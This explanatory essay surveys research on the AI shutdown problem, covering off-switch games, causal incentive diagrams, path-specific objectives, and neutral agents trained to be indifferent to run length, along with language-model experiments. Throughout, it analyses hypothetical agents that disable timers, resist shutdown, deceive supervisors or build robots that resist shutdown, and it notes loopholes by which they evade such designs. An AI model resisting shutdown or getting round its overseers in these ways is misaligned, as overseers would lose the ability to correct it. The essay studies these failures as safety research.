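The 1.2 per cent figure is so low because an unwanted booking loses only 5 points on average. If it lost 100 points, asking would be worthwhile up to an error rate of about 20 per cent. A robot that recognises a possible disaster will therefore still ask a fairly unreliable user. Neth worries about a robot that doesn't recognise one. It might be confident that people want a plan that stops climate change but turns the sky permanently orange, and even a single mistake of that kind can't be reversed.

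### When the robot knows things the user doesn't

The original game assumes that the user knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that a robot can have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational user whose goals it shares.

In the main example, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code earns 0.

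| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from the question. The user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 point. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user then knows that any code the assistant asks about is modern, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

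Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can make every decision without loss. When neither side does, the obvious remedies can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, telling the user the exact version instead of just its first digit makes the assistant ask less often. Letting the assistant send a few more messages can have the same effect, although an assistant that can report everything it has seen can always defer without loss.

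Bypassing the user here gives the user a higher payoff, but Garber and colleagues argue that the payoffs may not include everything the user cares about. If so, a designer might reasonably accept a lower score to get an assistant that always asks.

Asking a user for approval can be pointless if the user misreads why the agent is asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way. Retrieving the item is worth +430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a fault at 30 per cent, so would approve the retrieval at an expected value of +49. Asking carries a 100-point penalty and wouldn't change the decision, so the robot goes ahead and the shelf collapses. If both sides understood that the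 robot asks only when it has found a fault, the operator would stop the retrieval. Tong calculates that this understanding is worth 96 points on average, even though the robot is unsure how much the operator minds accidents.

### Robots that can't be talked out of a mistake

All these calculations assume that the user's response can change the robot's decision. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth 2 or −50, depending on what the user wants. In one robot in ten, a sign error in the reward function makes the −50 look like +54. In 5 per cent of games, a robot with this error has a user for whom the risky action is worth −50, and it takes the action and ignores the instruction to shut down. Averaged over all games, these losses alone come to 2.5 points per game, which is more than the 2 points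 a robot can earn in its best game.

If the designers instead hard-code obedience to the shutdown instruction, the user can average 0.9 points. But where the faulty robot can avoid the place where the button works, it does, and the expected loss returns. Carey concludes that designers need a shutdown mechanism that relies on one small, checked piece of code rather than on the whole system of beliefs being right.

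A robot can be impossible to correct even when its program has no errors. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot that helps a person build one of two block shapes. The only good next move for the shape the person wants is to place a block at the side. For the other shape, placing it at the side or on top is equally good. A robot that assumes the person is simply building will treat a side block as twice as likely under the wanted shape as under the other. If the robot initially gave the wanted shape probability b, the person's move can raise it to at most 2b/(1 + b), which is below one half when b is less than a third. In that case, the robot completes the wrong shape whatever the person does.

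The remedy is to treat the move as a deliberate hint, since someone who wanted the other shape could have made that clear by placing the block on top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough when every goal has an action that can single it out, a condition many tasks don't meet.

A more general objection is that the robot may have another way to learn what it needs to know. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves recognised that an agent with another source of the same information may disable its switch, learn, and only then decide. In the first example, a robot that could discover U by itself at a loss of half a point would expect 5.5 points from doing so, compared with 4.6 from waiting for a user who errs 10 per cent of the time.

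*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports a debate about this between Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Yudkowsky argues that a robot stops deferring once it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain, and that a robot that can foresee this point will protect itself beforehand. He adds that if its method of learning what people want is slightly wrong, it will settle on the wrong goal and nobody will be able to switch it off. Russell replies that a robot becomes certain of a terrible goal only if its designers ruled out the true one from the start, and that a robot with broad enough starting beliefs would keep asking permission for anything that might do harm. They disagree mainly about whether a robot could end up with a mistaken view of what people want that no evidence would correct, and Carey's sign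 error shows that a simple bug can produce one.

A robot that interacts with the user repeatedly has a further reason to stay on. Suppose the user switches it off to stop a bad action, but it expects to earn 5 points from another task tomorrow. It can accept that the action was bad and drop it, but stay on for the other task. Giving the user a separate "not that, but stay on" response removes this reason, because choosing "off" then implies that the user doesn't want the other task either. This works only as long as the robot trusts the user to pick the right response.

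### What a timer can tell the robot

Adam's braking suits this design well. A car that was unsure what Adam wanted would learn from his braking that he dislikes high speed, and would drive at a moderate speed. It would gain nothing from having another vehicle close behind, provided it understood that Adam was not braking because he was afraid to, not because he approved of the speed.

The nightly shutdown is harder. Suppose the robot thinks the long job is worth +20 with probability 0.75 and −20 otherwise, so its average value is still 10, and that stopping it at 2 a.m. leaves 0. If an informed person decides at 2 a.m. whether the job should continue, starting it and leaving the switch alone is worth 0.75 × 20 = 15 points. Disabling the switch is worth only 10 − 1 = 9, so the robot leaves it alone. The robot can also plan around the person's decision. If it thought the long job had only a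 15 per cent chance of being worth +20, starting that job would be worth 0.15 × 20 = 3 points, so it would do the short job, which is worth 4.

A timer stops good and bad jobs alike, so disabling it is again worth 9 points, while the short job is worth only 4. Like the lightning, the timer provides no information about the job, so uncertainty about the job gives the robot no reason to leave the timer on.

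But somebody set the timer, and that choice may be evidence of a need, such as quiet or maintenance after 2 a.m. Suppose running past 2 a.m. subtracts 15 points if the user has such a need, and let r be the probability the robot assigns to that. Disabling the timer is then worth 9 − 15r points, which is less than the 4 points for the short job when r exceeds one third. In that case, the robot does the short job and leaves the timer on, as the designers want.

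Whether r gets that high depends on why people set timers. Suppose the robot starts by assuming that 20 per cent of users need it off, and that all of them set a timer. If 30 per cent of the other users have a timer set, perhaps because it came switched on, then seeing one raises r to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3), or 45 per cent, and the robot does the short job. If 60 per cent of the others have one set, r is only 29 per cent and the robot disables the timer. If the long job were worth 100 points, disabling the timer would be worth at least 84 points whatever r was, unless the robot believed that the user would mind much more.

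The user may also have set the timer weeks ago, without knowing about tonight's job, while the robot doesn't know why the timer is there. As in the file-deletion game, each side lacks something the other knows, so asking is the natural step. With r at 29 per cent, asking is worth about 8.2 points before subtracting the penalty for disturbing the user, because most users would cancel the shutdown and the rest would get the short job. Disabling the timer is worth 4.6, so the robot asks when the penalty is less than about 3.6 points. At 1 a.m. the penalty may well be larger, and then the robot disables the timer without asking.

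## Designs that plan around overrides but take no credit for changing them

In the nightly-shutdown example, an indifferent agent starts the long job as if no shutdown were coming, and an agent that is unsure what its user wants may disable the timer. Other designs let the agent plan for the shutdown but give it no credit for changing the shutdown. They score each plan as if the shutdown came when it would have come without the agent's interference. To build such an agent, a designer needs a causal model to specify which of the agent's effects count.

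### Responding to a variable and controlling it

A *causal influence diagram* is such a map. Its arrows run from causes to effects. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for everything else. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent can observe that variable before it chooses. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to define two kinds of incentive.

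An agent has a *response incentive* on a variable if every optimal policy depends on it. It has an *instrumental control incentive*, or control incentive for short, if it could change its reward by influencing that variable. More exactly, let U be the total reward and X_d the value that variable X would take if the agent chose d. There is a control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, some choice d makes

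E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U].

The left side lets the decision act on X and on nothing else.

Both incentives have a test that uses only the arrows in the causal diagram. A control incentive requires a path from the decision through X to a reward. A response incentive requires a path from X to the decision, after the designer has removed any observations that can't help the agent choose. A path makes an incentive possible but doesn't guarantee it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that the control test also works for a formal definition of intention, which concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy.

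If the agent can't disable the timer, the nightly shutdown has these arrows:

timer setting → choice of job

timer setting → shutdown → reward

choice of job → reward

The agent has a response incentive on the timer setting, because moving the timer to 4 a.m. would change the best choice from the short job to the long one. It has no control incentive on the timer or the shutdown, because no arrow leads from its choice to either. *Incentives from a causal perspective* gives the everyday example of Mr Jones, who would like to control the weather for the sake of his grass but can't. An agent that can't affect an override can therefore anticipate it without any incentive to resist it.

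The option to disable the timer adds an arrow from the agent's choice to the shutdown. This completes a path from the choice through the shutdown to the reward, and the agent now has a control incentive. The incentive is worth 5 points, the difference in reward between disabling the timer and doing the short job.

The two ways of resisting that Langlois and Everitt describe are special cases. They add the override rule P_A to the diagram, with arrows to the agent's policy and to every executed action. The policy can respond to the rule only if two paths lead from the rule to the same reward, one through the policy and one around it. The agent then has a reason to control the point where the paths meet. If they meet before the path through the policy reaches a state, the diagram allows an *adversarial policy incentive*, such as looking harmless to an inspector. If they meet at a state or later,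 the diagram allows an *adversarial state incentive*, such as disabling a switch.

"Adversarial" here covers more than resisting an override. An agent that does the short job because of the shutdown also steers towards a state in which the override does less harm, so its diagram contains the same pair of paths. Q-learning has neither incentive because its diagram has no arrows from the rule to the executed actions, so it also has no reason to plan for the shutdown. To preserve this planning, a designer has to keep those arrows and remove only the arrows from the agent to the override.

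### Scoring a plan against a baseline

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) cut arrows this way in the model they use to score the agent. They call part of an environment *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Their examples include a person's political beliefs and the program that calculates an agent's reward.

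Let a be the action the agent is considering, ā a default action, and Z the delicate variable. Z_a and Z_ā are the values Z would take after each action, and π is the policy the agent expects to follow later. An ordinary agent maximises the expected value of U(a, π, Z_a). An agent with a *path-specific objective* maximises the expected value of

U(a, π, Z_ā).

The agent gets credit for every effect of its action except those that come from changing Z. The score still depends on Z through Z_ā, so the agent plans for it, but its choice of a cannot change Z_ā.

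To train such an agent, the designer draws the diagram, marks the delicate variables and chooses a default. A simulator then computes how those variables would develop from the present situation under the default. The agent trains on rewards calculated with the simulated values in place of the real ones. The simulated values must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, and the usual convergence proofs apply only if those values don't depend on its current policy either.

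Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get these values. The most principled is to simulate a policy the designer trusts. If that is too hard, the designer can use a rule for how the variable tends to change, or keep it at its present value.

Their first experiment is a toy problem in which an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent does so and earns 10. If the designers could put a penalty of 11 on pushing people, taking the short path this way would earn −1. The agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path because it scores the short one as if the person were still there.

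This agent still responds to changes it has no incentive to cause. When 10 per cent of its moves were random, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short path. It averaged 1.43 points, or 0.9 with the penalty.

The second experiment simulated a website where small neural networks recommended articles to ten types of user and earned a point per click. Users who clicked came back more often, and all users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Every ten steps, the best networks replaced the worst. Farquhar and colleagues treated the users' preferences, but not their loyalty, as delicate, because winning loyalty through good recommendations is acceptable.

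Scoring the networks with users' preferences held at a baseline reduced preference drift. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Preferences still drifted, as they did even with completely random recommendations, because in this simulation any article changes the user who sees it.

Neither experiment contains an override, so the evidence that this approach would work for overrides comes from calculation.

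### The nightly shutdown with a baseline

Suppose the designers treat the shutdown as the delicate variable and leaving the timer alone as the default. The short job then scores 4, and the long job scores 0 because the baseline shutdown cuts it off. Disabling the timer scores −1 because the agent loses a point for it and the simulated shutdown still comes. So the agent does the short job and leaves the timer on, as the designers want. If the shutdown comes with probability p, the scores are as follows:

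| Chance of shutdown | Long job | Short job | Disable the timer | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 9 | Long job |
| 0.3 | 7 | 4 | 6 | Long job |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | Either job |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Short job |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | −1 | Short job |

Disabling the timer always scores one point less than starting the long job and leaving the timer alone, however much the long job is worth. When the shutdown is certain, the competence cost falls from 9 points to 5, and the agent could recover those 5 only by preventing the shutdown.

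The agent also saves its work when that helps. If saving would make an unfinished long job worth 5 points, the agent starts the long job and saves, whereas the indifferent agent had no reason to save. The agent also adapts when plans change, unlike one whose designers wrote the 2 a.m. limit into its goal. The simulation starts from the timer's current setting, so if someone cancels the shutdown, the baseline no longer includes it and the agent does the long job.

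The agent also gets no credit for asking the user to move the shutdown timer, even though asking is an acceptable way to change the shutdown. The only benefit of asking comes from changing the shutdown, which the agent's score doesn't count.

### Fixing the event or fixing the rule

This weakness is clearer in the example of the driver who brakes whenever the car goes fast, unless a vehicle is close behind. A baseline for the braking itself gives the car no credit for avoiding braking, whether the car does so by slowing down or by making the driver afraid to brake.

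Suppose braking adds 8 minutes at any speed, and getting a vehicle close behind takes a little effort. If the driver brakes in the baseline, the car's predicted trip time is 20 minutes at high speed and 24 at moderate speed. If the driver doesn't brake in the baseline, the predictions are 12 and 16 minutes. With either baseline, the car goes fast, the driver brakes, and the trip takes 20 minutes, the same as for a car that ignores the driver.

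The designer could instead fix the driver's rule and let the car's behaviour determine when the rule leads to braking. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) draws this distinction between a variable's value and its mechanism, the rule that produces the value. In its example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right to find cheese, which is on the right 90 per cent of the time. The mouse moves the way it chooses 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way otherwise, so choosing right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time. The mouse can't adapt to a single slip that happens after it has learned its habits. But if the ice changes so that the mouse has a 75 per cent chance of slipping on every trial, it can learn to choose left, which again gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time.

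A car that plans with the driver's rule for when to brake learns that driving at a moderate speed keeps the driver from braking. It learns that having a vehicle close behind does too, because the rule makes an exception for that case. If the car treats the rule as fixed when it plans, it can't gain by changing the rule, for example by persuading the driver that braking is dangerous, but it can still gain by exploiting the rule as it stands.

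The remedy is to cut the arrow from the traffic behind to the braking and keep the arrow from the car's speed. The simulator then predicts braking from the speed the car actually chooses and the traffic that would have been behind it under the default.

| What stays at its baseline | Go fast | Moderate speed | Go fast with a vehicle close behind | Car's choice | Actual trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
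| The event: the driver brakes | 20 | 24 | 20 | Go fast | 20 |
| The event: the driver doesn't brake | 12 | 16 | 12 | Go fast | 20 |
| The driver's rule | 20 | 16 | 12 | Close vehicle | 12 |
| The rule and the traffic behind | 20 | 16 | 20 | Moderate speed | 16 |

For the timer, holding the event fixed was enough, because no way of doing the job should affect the time of the shutdown. When people react to what a machine does, the designer needs the design in the last row, which is much more demanding to build.

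The designer has to know everything that makes the driver brake or hold back, and decide which of these causes the car may use. The training records must also include all of these causes, including the gap behind the car. Farquhar and colleagues point out that psychological variables such as beliefs are hard to observe, and the driver's fear is one of these.

Acceptable and unacceptable influence sometimes follow the same arrows in the diagram. For both the robot arm that cleared bottles carefully and the simulated one that failed on purpose, how the attempts go affects the person's trust, which affects whether the person intervenes. Choosing between arrows can't distinguish the two robots unless the diagram also represents whether an attempt reflects what the robot can really do.

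The same problem arises in the world where a supervisor checks the agent in simulation. If the designer fixes the verdict at "pass", the agent behaves like Q-learning, and if the designer fixes it at "fail", the agent retreats to the simulation, as Empirical Sarsa did. If the designer lets the agent influence the verdict, the agent can gain by deceiving the supervisor.

### Choosing the baseline

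Even with a simple timer, the design fails if the designer chooses the wrong baseline. At 1 a.m. the agent is running. If the designer holds that running state fixed, as in the simplest of Farquhar and colleagues' three methods, the simulated agent runs all night. The long job scores 10 again, so the agent starts it and earns nothing. The designer has to hold the timer's setting fixed instead.

A default policy can be uninformative because it never provokes the override. Suppose a guard always stops a robot at a certain door, and the default is to wait in the corridor. The guard never stops the robot under that default, so the robot plans to go through the door. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar drawback in agents that follow the reward function they would have been given if they had acted safely.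 Such an agent may ignore a real correction from its user if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy.

*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) describes an early version of the approach that uses the agent's own policy as the default. Taylor tries it on a ten-step game in which the agent can make a paperclip at each step and a person presses a shutdown button once there are eight. The agent earns a point for each step it spends shut down if the person presses the button, and a point per paperclip otherwise.

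Making seven paperclips and stopping would earn 7 points. If the agent expects to do this, its baseline contains no button press, so making ten looks better. If it expects to make ten, its baseline contains a press, so shutting down at once looks better. Only a random mixture of plans is consistent. A commenter calculated one in which the agent keeps making paperclips with probability 5/9 and otherwise shuts down immediately, earning 1.1 points on average. A default of making no paperclips does little better, because the agent then makes eight, does not expect the button press and earns 2. If the designer instead fixes the person's rule and assumes that the button stays intact, no plan scores higher than making seven and stopping.

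Another comment on Taylor's proposal shows that the agent can overlook warnings. Suppose a coin toss decides whether somebody will press the button, and the agent sees how the coin lands. Its baseline still treats a press as 50% likely, so it makes the same choice either way. Farquhar and colleagues' baselines avoid this by starting from the present situation, which includes the result of the toss.

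### Damage that the agent has no reason to avoid

An agent that gains nothing by breaking its off switch also has no reason to avoid breaking it. Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate variable *stable* if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to harm it, and their method is safe only for stable variables. They know of no general way to prove that a variable is stable, though a single counterexample is enough to disprove it.

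Suppose unplugging the timer makes the short job slightly easier, which is worth 0.1 points. The agent unplugs it, because its score assumes that the shutdown will still come. The next simulation starts with the timer unplugged, so if there is still a job worth doing after 2 a.m., the agent keeps working. It would be using an accident it had no incentive to cause, like the agent that took the short path once the person was in the river.

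Everitt, Hutter and colleagues find the same trade-off in agents whose users can change their reward function. Agents that plan for such changes have a reason to protect the function from accidents, but also from the user. Agents that ignore the changes protect it from neither, so the better choice depends on whether accidents or resistance to the user is the greater risk.

For a timer, a designer can reduce the problem by adding a small penalty for damaging it. For an ordinary agent, the penalty has to grow with the value of the long job. With the shutdown at its baseline, escaping it earns nothing, so the penalty only has to outweigh incidental gains such as the 0.1 points. This works for a switch, where damage is easy to detect. A penalty is harder to write for changes to a driver's willingness to brake, which is why Farquhar and colleagues avoid writing rewards for delicate variables.

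Side effects can also look like deliberate resistance. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) discusses a mobile game that matches new players against opponents with a flashy, expensive sword, so that the new players lose and buy one. A designer can score the matches as if players' opinions of the swords hadn't changed. But Armstrong and Gorman warn that if those opinions are correlated with something that still counts toward the score, the algorithm can learn to act as if it were manipulating them. The car has the same problem if the lane where vehicles follow closely is also the quicker one. It will choose that lane for its speed, and the driver will be just as afraid to brake.

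In a reply, Holtman therefore prefers to say that such designs "suppress" an incentive rather than remove it. Holtman's example shows that suppression can still be useful. A website suggests five posts in turn, and a user follows each link to a cat post with probability 0.5. The user follows the first link to a panda post with probability 0.4. If they follow it, they become fond of pandas and follow all the rest. Panda posts get 2 clicks on average and cat posts about 1. A recommender that assumes the user's opinions never change expects only 0.66 clicks from pandas, so it shows cats.

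### When the diagram is wrong

This approach depends on the designer finding every path from the agent to the override. Suppose the timer follows the computer's clock, and the agent can set the clock back by giving up one point. If the designer cuts the arrow from "disable the timer" but overlooks the path through the clock, the agent will set the clock back because doing so scores 9 points.

A diagram can also be misleading even when it looks right. Everitt, Carey and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that it would get no reward for changing the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the model learned from past clicks, its predictions already include the effects of earlier recommendations on users. The recommender's policy then depends on how people's opinions change, although no path in the diagram shows this.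 Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path tests are reliable only if the mechanisms of the non-decision variables don't depend on one another.

The same thing could happen to a car whose engineers update its baseline every month from recent trips. If the car has been driving with vehicles close behind, the records show less braking at high speed, and next month's baseline rewards going fast. The car's behaviour has then changed its baseline, which it couldn't do within a single trip.

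Experiments can't fully check the scores either. A path-specific score for the car depends on what would happen if a vehicle were close behind and the driver reacted as if the road were empty. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments can't in general determine such quantities without further assumptions when effects extend over more than one step. A simulator can calculate them, but only as accurately as it models the driver.

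## Designs with no preference about how long they run

Another approach, which needs no causal diagram, changes the agent's preferences so that it never prefers a longer run to a shorter one, or the reverse. The idea grew out of three theorems that Thornley proved in *The shutdown problem* (2024). Thornley's shutdown problem is to meet all of Soares and colleagues' requirements for an agent with a shutdown button except the one about helper agents.

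### Why ordinary preferences lead to tampering

In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only how likely a press is. If it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, it will reliably try to prevent one. If it prefers what follows a press, it will try to cause one. The theorem assumes that the agent:

- plans at least one step ahead;
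- has preferences that don't run in circles or depend on what else is on offer;
- wants better chances of the outcomes it prefers, and doesn't mind a swap between outcomes it considers equal;
- doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.

An agent that was indifferent to a press of its shutdown button would have no reason to tamper with it, but the second theorem shows that such indifference is rare. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that if it doesn't prefer either of two options, it values them exactly equally. Any improvement to one option then makes the agent prefer it. Suppose an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and always prefers more facts when the length is the same. Each of the 6 possible short runs can tie with at most one of the 6 long runs, so the agent has a preference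 about its own shutdown in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

According to the third theorem, more patient agents will give up more to influence the button. If the fact-finding agent is patient enough to prefer 101 facts in the second step to 50 in the first, it will give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown before the second step.

In the nightly-shutdown example, suppose the agent values a point in the second hour at a fraction k of a point in the first. Disabling the timer is then worth 10k − 1 points and the short job 4, so the agent disables the timer when k is above 0.5. It would give up at most 10k − 4 points to do so, which is 1 point at k = 0.5 and 5 points at k = 0.9. An agent with k below 0.5 leaves the timer alone, but if k is below 0.4 it picks the short job even on nights without a shutdown. Thornley describes this as a trade-off between patience, which a useful agent needs, and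 willingness to shut down.

Thorstad objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A dog may want to keep something in its mouth and still drop it when told to. A request to shut down may convince an agent that carrying on would do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will mind tampering with the button after such a request. Thornley had already considered training agents to dislike tampering. He argues that an agent might learn to avoid only the methods its trainers punished, or that its dislike might be too weak when it has unusually much to gain. The theorem doesn't show how much future agents will care about people's wishes.

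### Comparing only runs of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents with incomplete preferences. An agent should have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens to the agent up to its shutdown, and its length is the number of steps before then.

Here, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. People sometimes have incomplete preferences of this kind. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. An agent that satisfies POST goes further, because it keeps choosing at random between a longer run and a shorter one however much the longer run is improved.

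An agent that resisted shutdown at random would be dangerous. Thornley replies that outside a training game, no option guarantees how long the agent will run. Shutdown buttons can fail, and so can attempts to resist shutdown, so a competent agent will always see some chance of each length, whatever it does. For choices of this kind, Thornley derives a further principle, *neutrality*, which says that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability from one length to another. The derivation also assumes that an agent won't give anything up to make some outcomes likelier if it has no preference among them. For example, a customer with no preference among flavours won't pay the seller to make one of them likelier in a random draw.

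In one example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow or resist being shut down after the first step. If it allows the shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip in the first step and has a 10 per cent chance of running for a second step and making 2 more, for an average of 1.2. If it resists, it makes none in the first step but has a 90 per cent chance of running for a second and making 2, for an average of 1.8. An ordinary agent, which maximises the average, therefore resists. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of run. Allowing the shutdown gives 1 paperclip instead of 0 if the run lasts one step, and 3 instead of 2 if it lasts two, so the neutral agent allows it.

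Neutrality doesn't decide between two plans if each is better at a different length. With a few more assumptions, Thornley derives a stronger version that does. Let U(a, l) be the expected reward from plan a if the run has length l. The two kinds of agent maximise

Ordinary agent: Σₗ P(l | a) U(a, l)

Neutral agent, stronger version: Σₗ wₗ U(a, l)

The weights wₗ are part of the agent's preferences, and training sets them. The agent can know that a plan makes a long run more likely, but that knowledge doesn't affect its choice.

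Only a shutdown signal ends a trajectory. A neutral rubbish-collecting robot will therefore wait for a gap in the traffic, because being crushed by a car would stop it from getting more reward without making the trajectory any shorter. But the design does nothing about overrides that don't end the trajectory. A neutral car would still plan around a driver's braking and still gain from having another vehicle close behind.

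### Training an agent to choose at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained agents to satisfy POST in small grids that contain coins and a button that delays the shutdown. The agent plays the same grid many times in a series and can't tell one attempt from another. On attempt i, a coin worth c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most coins the agent could have collected in a run of that length. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that has made four long runs in a row gets 0.81 times the usual reward for a fifth long run and 1.23 times for a short one. It would do well to alternate, but it can't remember what it did last time, so its best policy is to choose each length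 half the time and collect as many coins as possible at whichever length it chooses. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for this reward has both properties.

Each property has a score. The *neutrality* score is the entropy of the lengths the agent chooses, −Σₗ P(l) log₂ P(l), which is 1 for an even split between two lengths and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. The *usefulness* score is the share of the coins available at the chosen length that the agent collects. By this measure, an agent that collects 2 coins out of 2 in a short run is as useful as one that collects 4 out of 4 in a long run.

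Standard Q-learning can't learn to choose at random, so the experiments used a version of REINFORCE. The agents learned to be both useful and neutral in these grids, and didn't need many more attempts than agents with an ordinary reward.

In *Towards shutdownable agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with neural networks, on grids that the agents hadn't seen in training. Agents trained with PPO and A2C had neutrality scores of 0.75 and 0.77. A score of 0.75 means choosing one length about 79 per cent of the time, rather than 50 per cent. Both had usefulness scores of 0.74, respectively 11 and 18 per cent higher than agents with an ordinary reward. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so the new reward seems to have helped with generalisation.

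The same researchers then trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written choices between good and bad plans of two lengths. Before training, Qwen chose the longer run 99.5 per cent of the time and Llama 79 per cent. After training, both chose it about half the time and almost never picked a bad plan.

A harder test measured whether the models would accept lower scores at each run length to delay a shutdown, which they had never practised. In each of 500 questions, delaying raised the overall average score but lowered the score at every run length, so a neutral agent should always decline.

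| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Questions where paying is the likeliest answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The near-complete success in the second row applies only to a model that always gives its most likely answer. A model that samples its answers, as most chatbots do, would still give up some of its score to influence shutdown in about a quarter to a third of cases. Cullen and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned neutrality or just to avoid influencing shutdown. Qwen favoured influencing it when that improved the score at every length, as the theory predicts, but Llama was reluctant even then.

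### The timer at 1 a.m.

If the 2 a.m. shutdown is certain, the short job and the ruined long job both give runs that end at 2 a.m. The agent prefers the short job's 4 points to the ruined job's 0, so it plans for the shutdown. But it has no preference between the short job and disabling the timer, which gives a longer run worth 9 points. The training reward treats these two options equally because it scores each run against the points available in a run of that length, and 4 out of 4 and 9 out of 9 are both perfect scores. The trained agent does the short job on half the nights and disables the timer on the other half.

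If the timer instead fails one night in a million, and disabling it can also fail, then every plan has some chance of each run length, so neutrality applies. Let w be the weight on a shutdown at 2 a.m. and 1 − w the weight on running until 3 a.m.

| Plan | If the shutdown comes | If it doesn't | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long job | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) |
| Short job | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Disable the timer, then long job | −1 | 9 | 9 − 10w |

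Disabling the timer scores one point less than the long job in both columns, so the agent never does it. Neutrality alone doesn't rank the two jobs, because each is better in one column. An agent with no further principle would choose between them at random and average about 2 points a night.

The weighted scores rank them, and they match those of the baseline design with w in place of the chance of a shutdown. The baseline agent used tonight's chance, however, whereas w stays fixed. With equal weights, the long job scores 5, so the agent starts it and earns nothing, for a competence cost of 9 points. With w = 0.9 it does the short job, but it also does so on nights when nobody has set the timer, which loses 6 points. The designer can pick the better weight for a typical night (above 0.6 if more than 60 per cent of nights have a shutdown), but the agent then makes the same choice every night.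 A designer could train it to use other weights when it sees a timer, but the designer would then be the one anticipating the shutdown.

Armstrong's and Holtman's indifferent agents make long investments even when a shutdown will almost certainly come first. Thornley counts avoiding this mistake as an advantage of neutral agents, but a neutral agent avoids it only if its weights are roughly right for the situation.

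### Small chances that count in full

Hudson argues that the proposal treats very small chances of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed, which can lower performance and fails to make the agent fully corrigible. "Guaranteed" is a little strong, since the agent gives survival a fixed weight below 1. But the long job at equal weights is an example of the problem, because the agent plans for a night that comes once in a million times. A lower weight on long runs would help here, but it would make the agent short-sighted wherever shutdown is unlikely.

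The same feature can give a neutral agent a reason to resist. Suppose the paperclip agent reasons that if it resists and survives, it must be powerful, and could then make 10 paperclips in the second step instead of 2. Resisting now looks better if the run is long and worse if it is short, and an agent that gives the two cases equal weight resists. Thornley replies that it would resist feebly, because it gains nothing from success itself and the effort uses up resources. In the example, the attempt that uses the fewest resources raises its chance of continuing to run from 10 to 10.01 per cent.

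Another loophole resembles the gamble that Holtman simulated. An agent has earned 2 dollars, and a coin toss decides what comes next. After heads, it will run for a third step and earn nothing more. After tails, it will probably shut down before the third step, but would earn 3 more dollars if it didn't. Its total earnings average 2.50 dollars across the runs that reach the third step. If it first builds a robot that resists shutdown after tails, a larger share of those longer runs follow tails, and the average rises to 3.33 dollars. An agent that gives shorter and longer runs equal weight would pay up to about 42 cents for the robot. Thornley acknowledges the problem but expects it to be minor, since building such a robot will usually be expensive and an agent that won't pay to hide it will be easy to catch.

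### Thorstad's tax dodger

Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone who argues against paying taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they'd be better off having kept the money. The argument fails because paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent likewise makes the best of each possible run length and ignores how its choice affects how long it runs.

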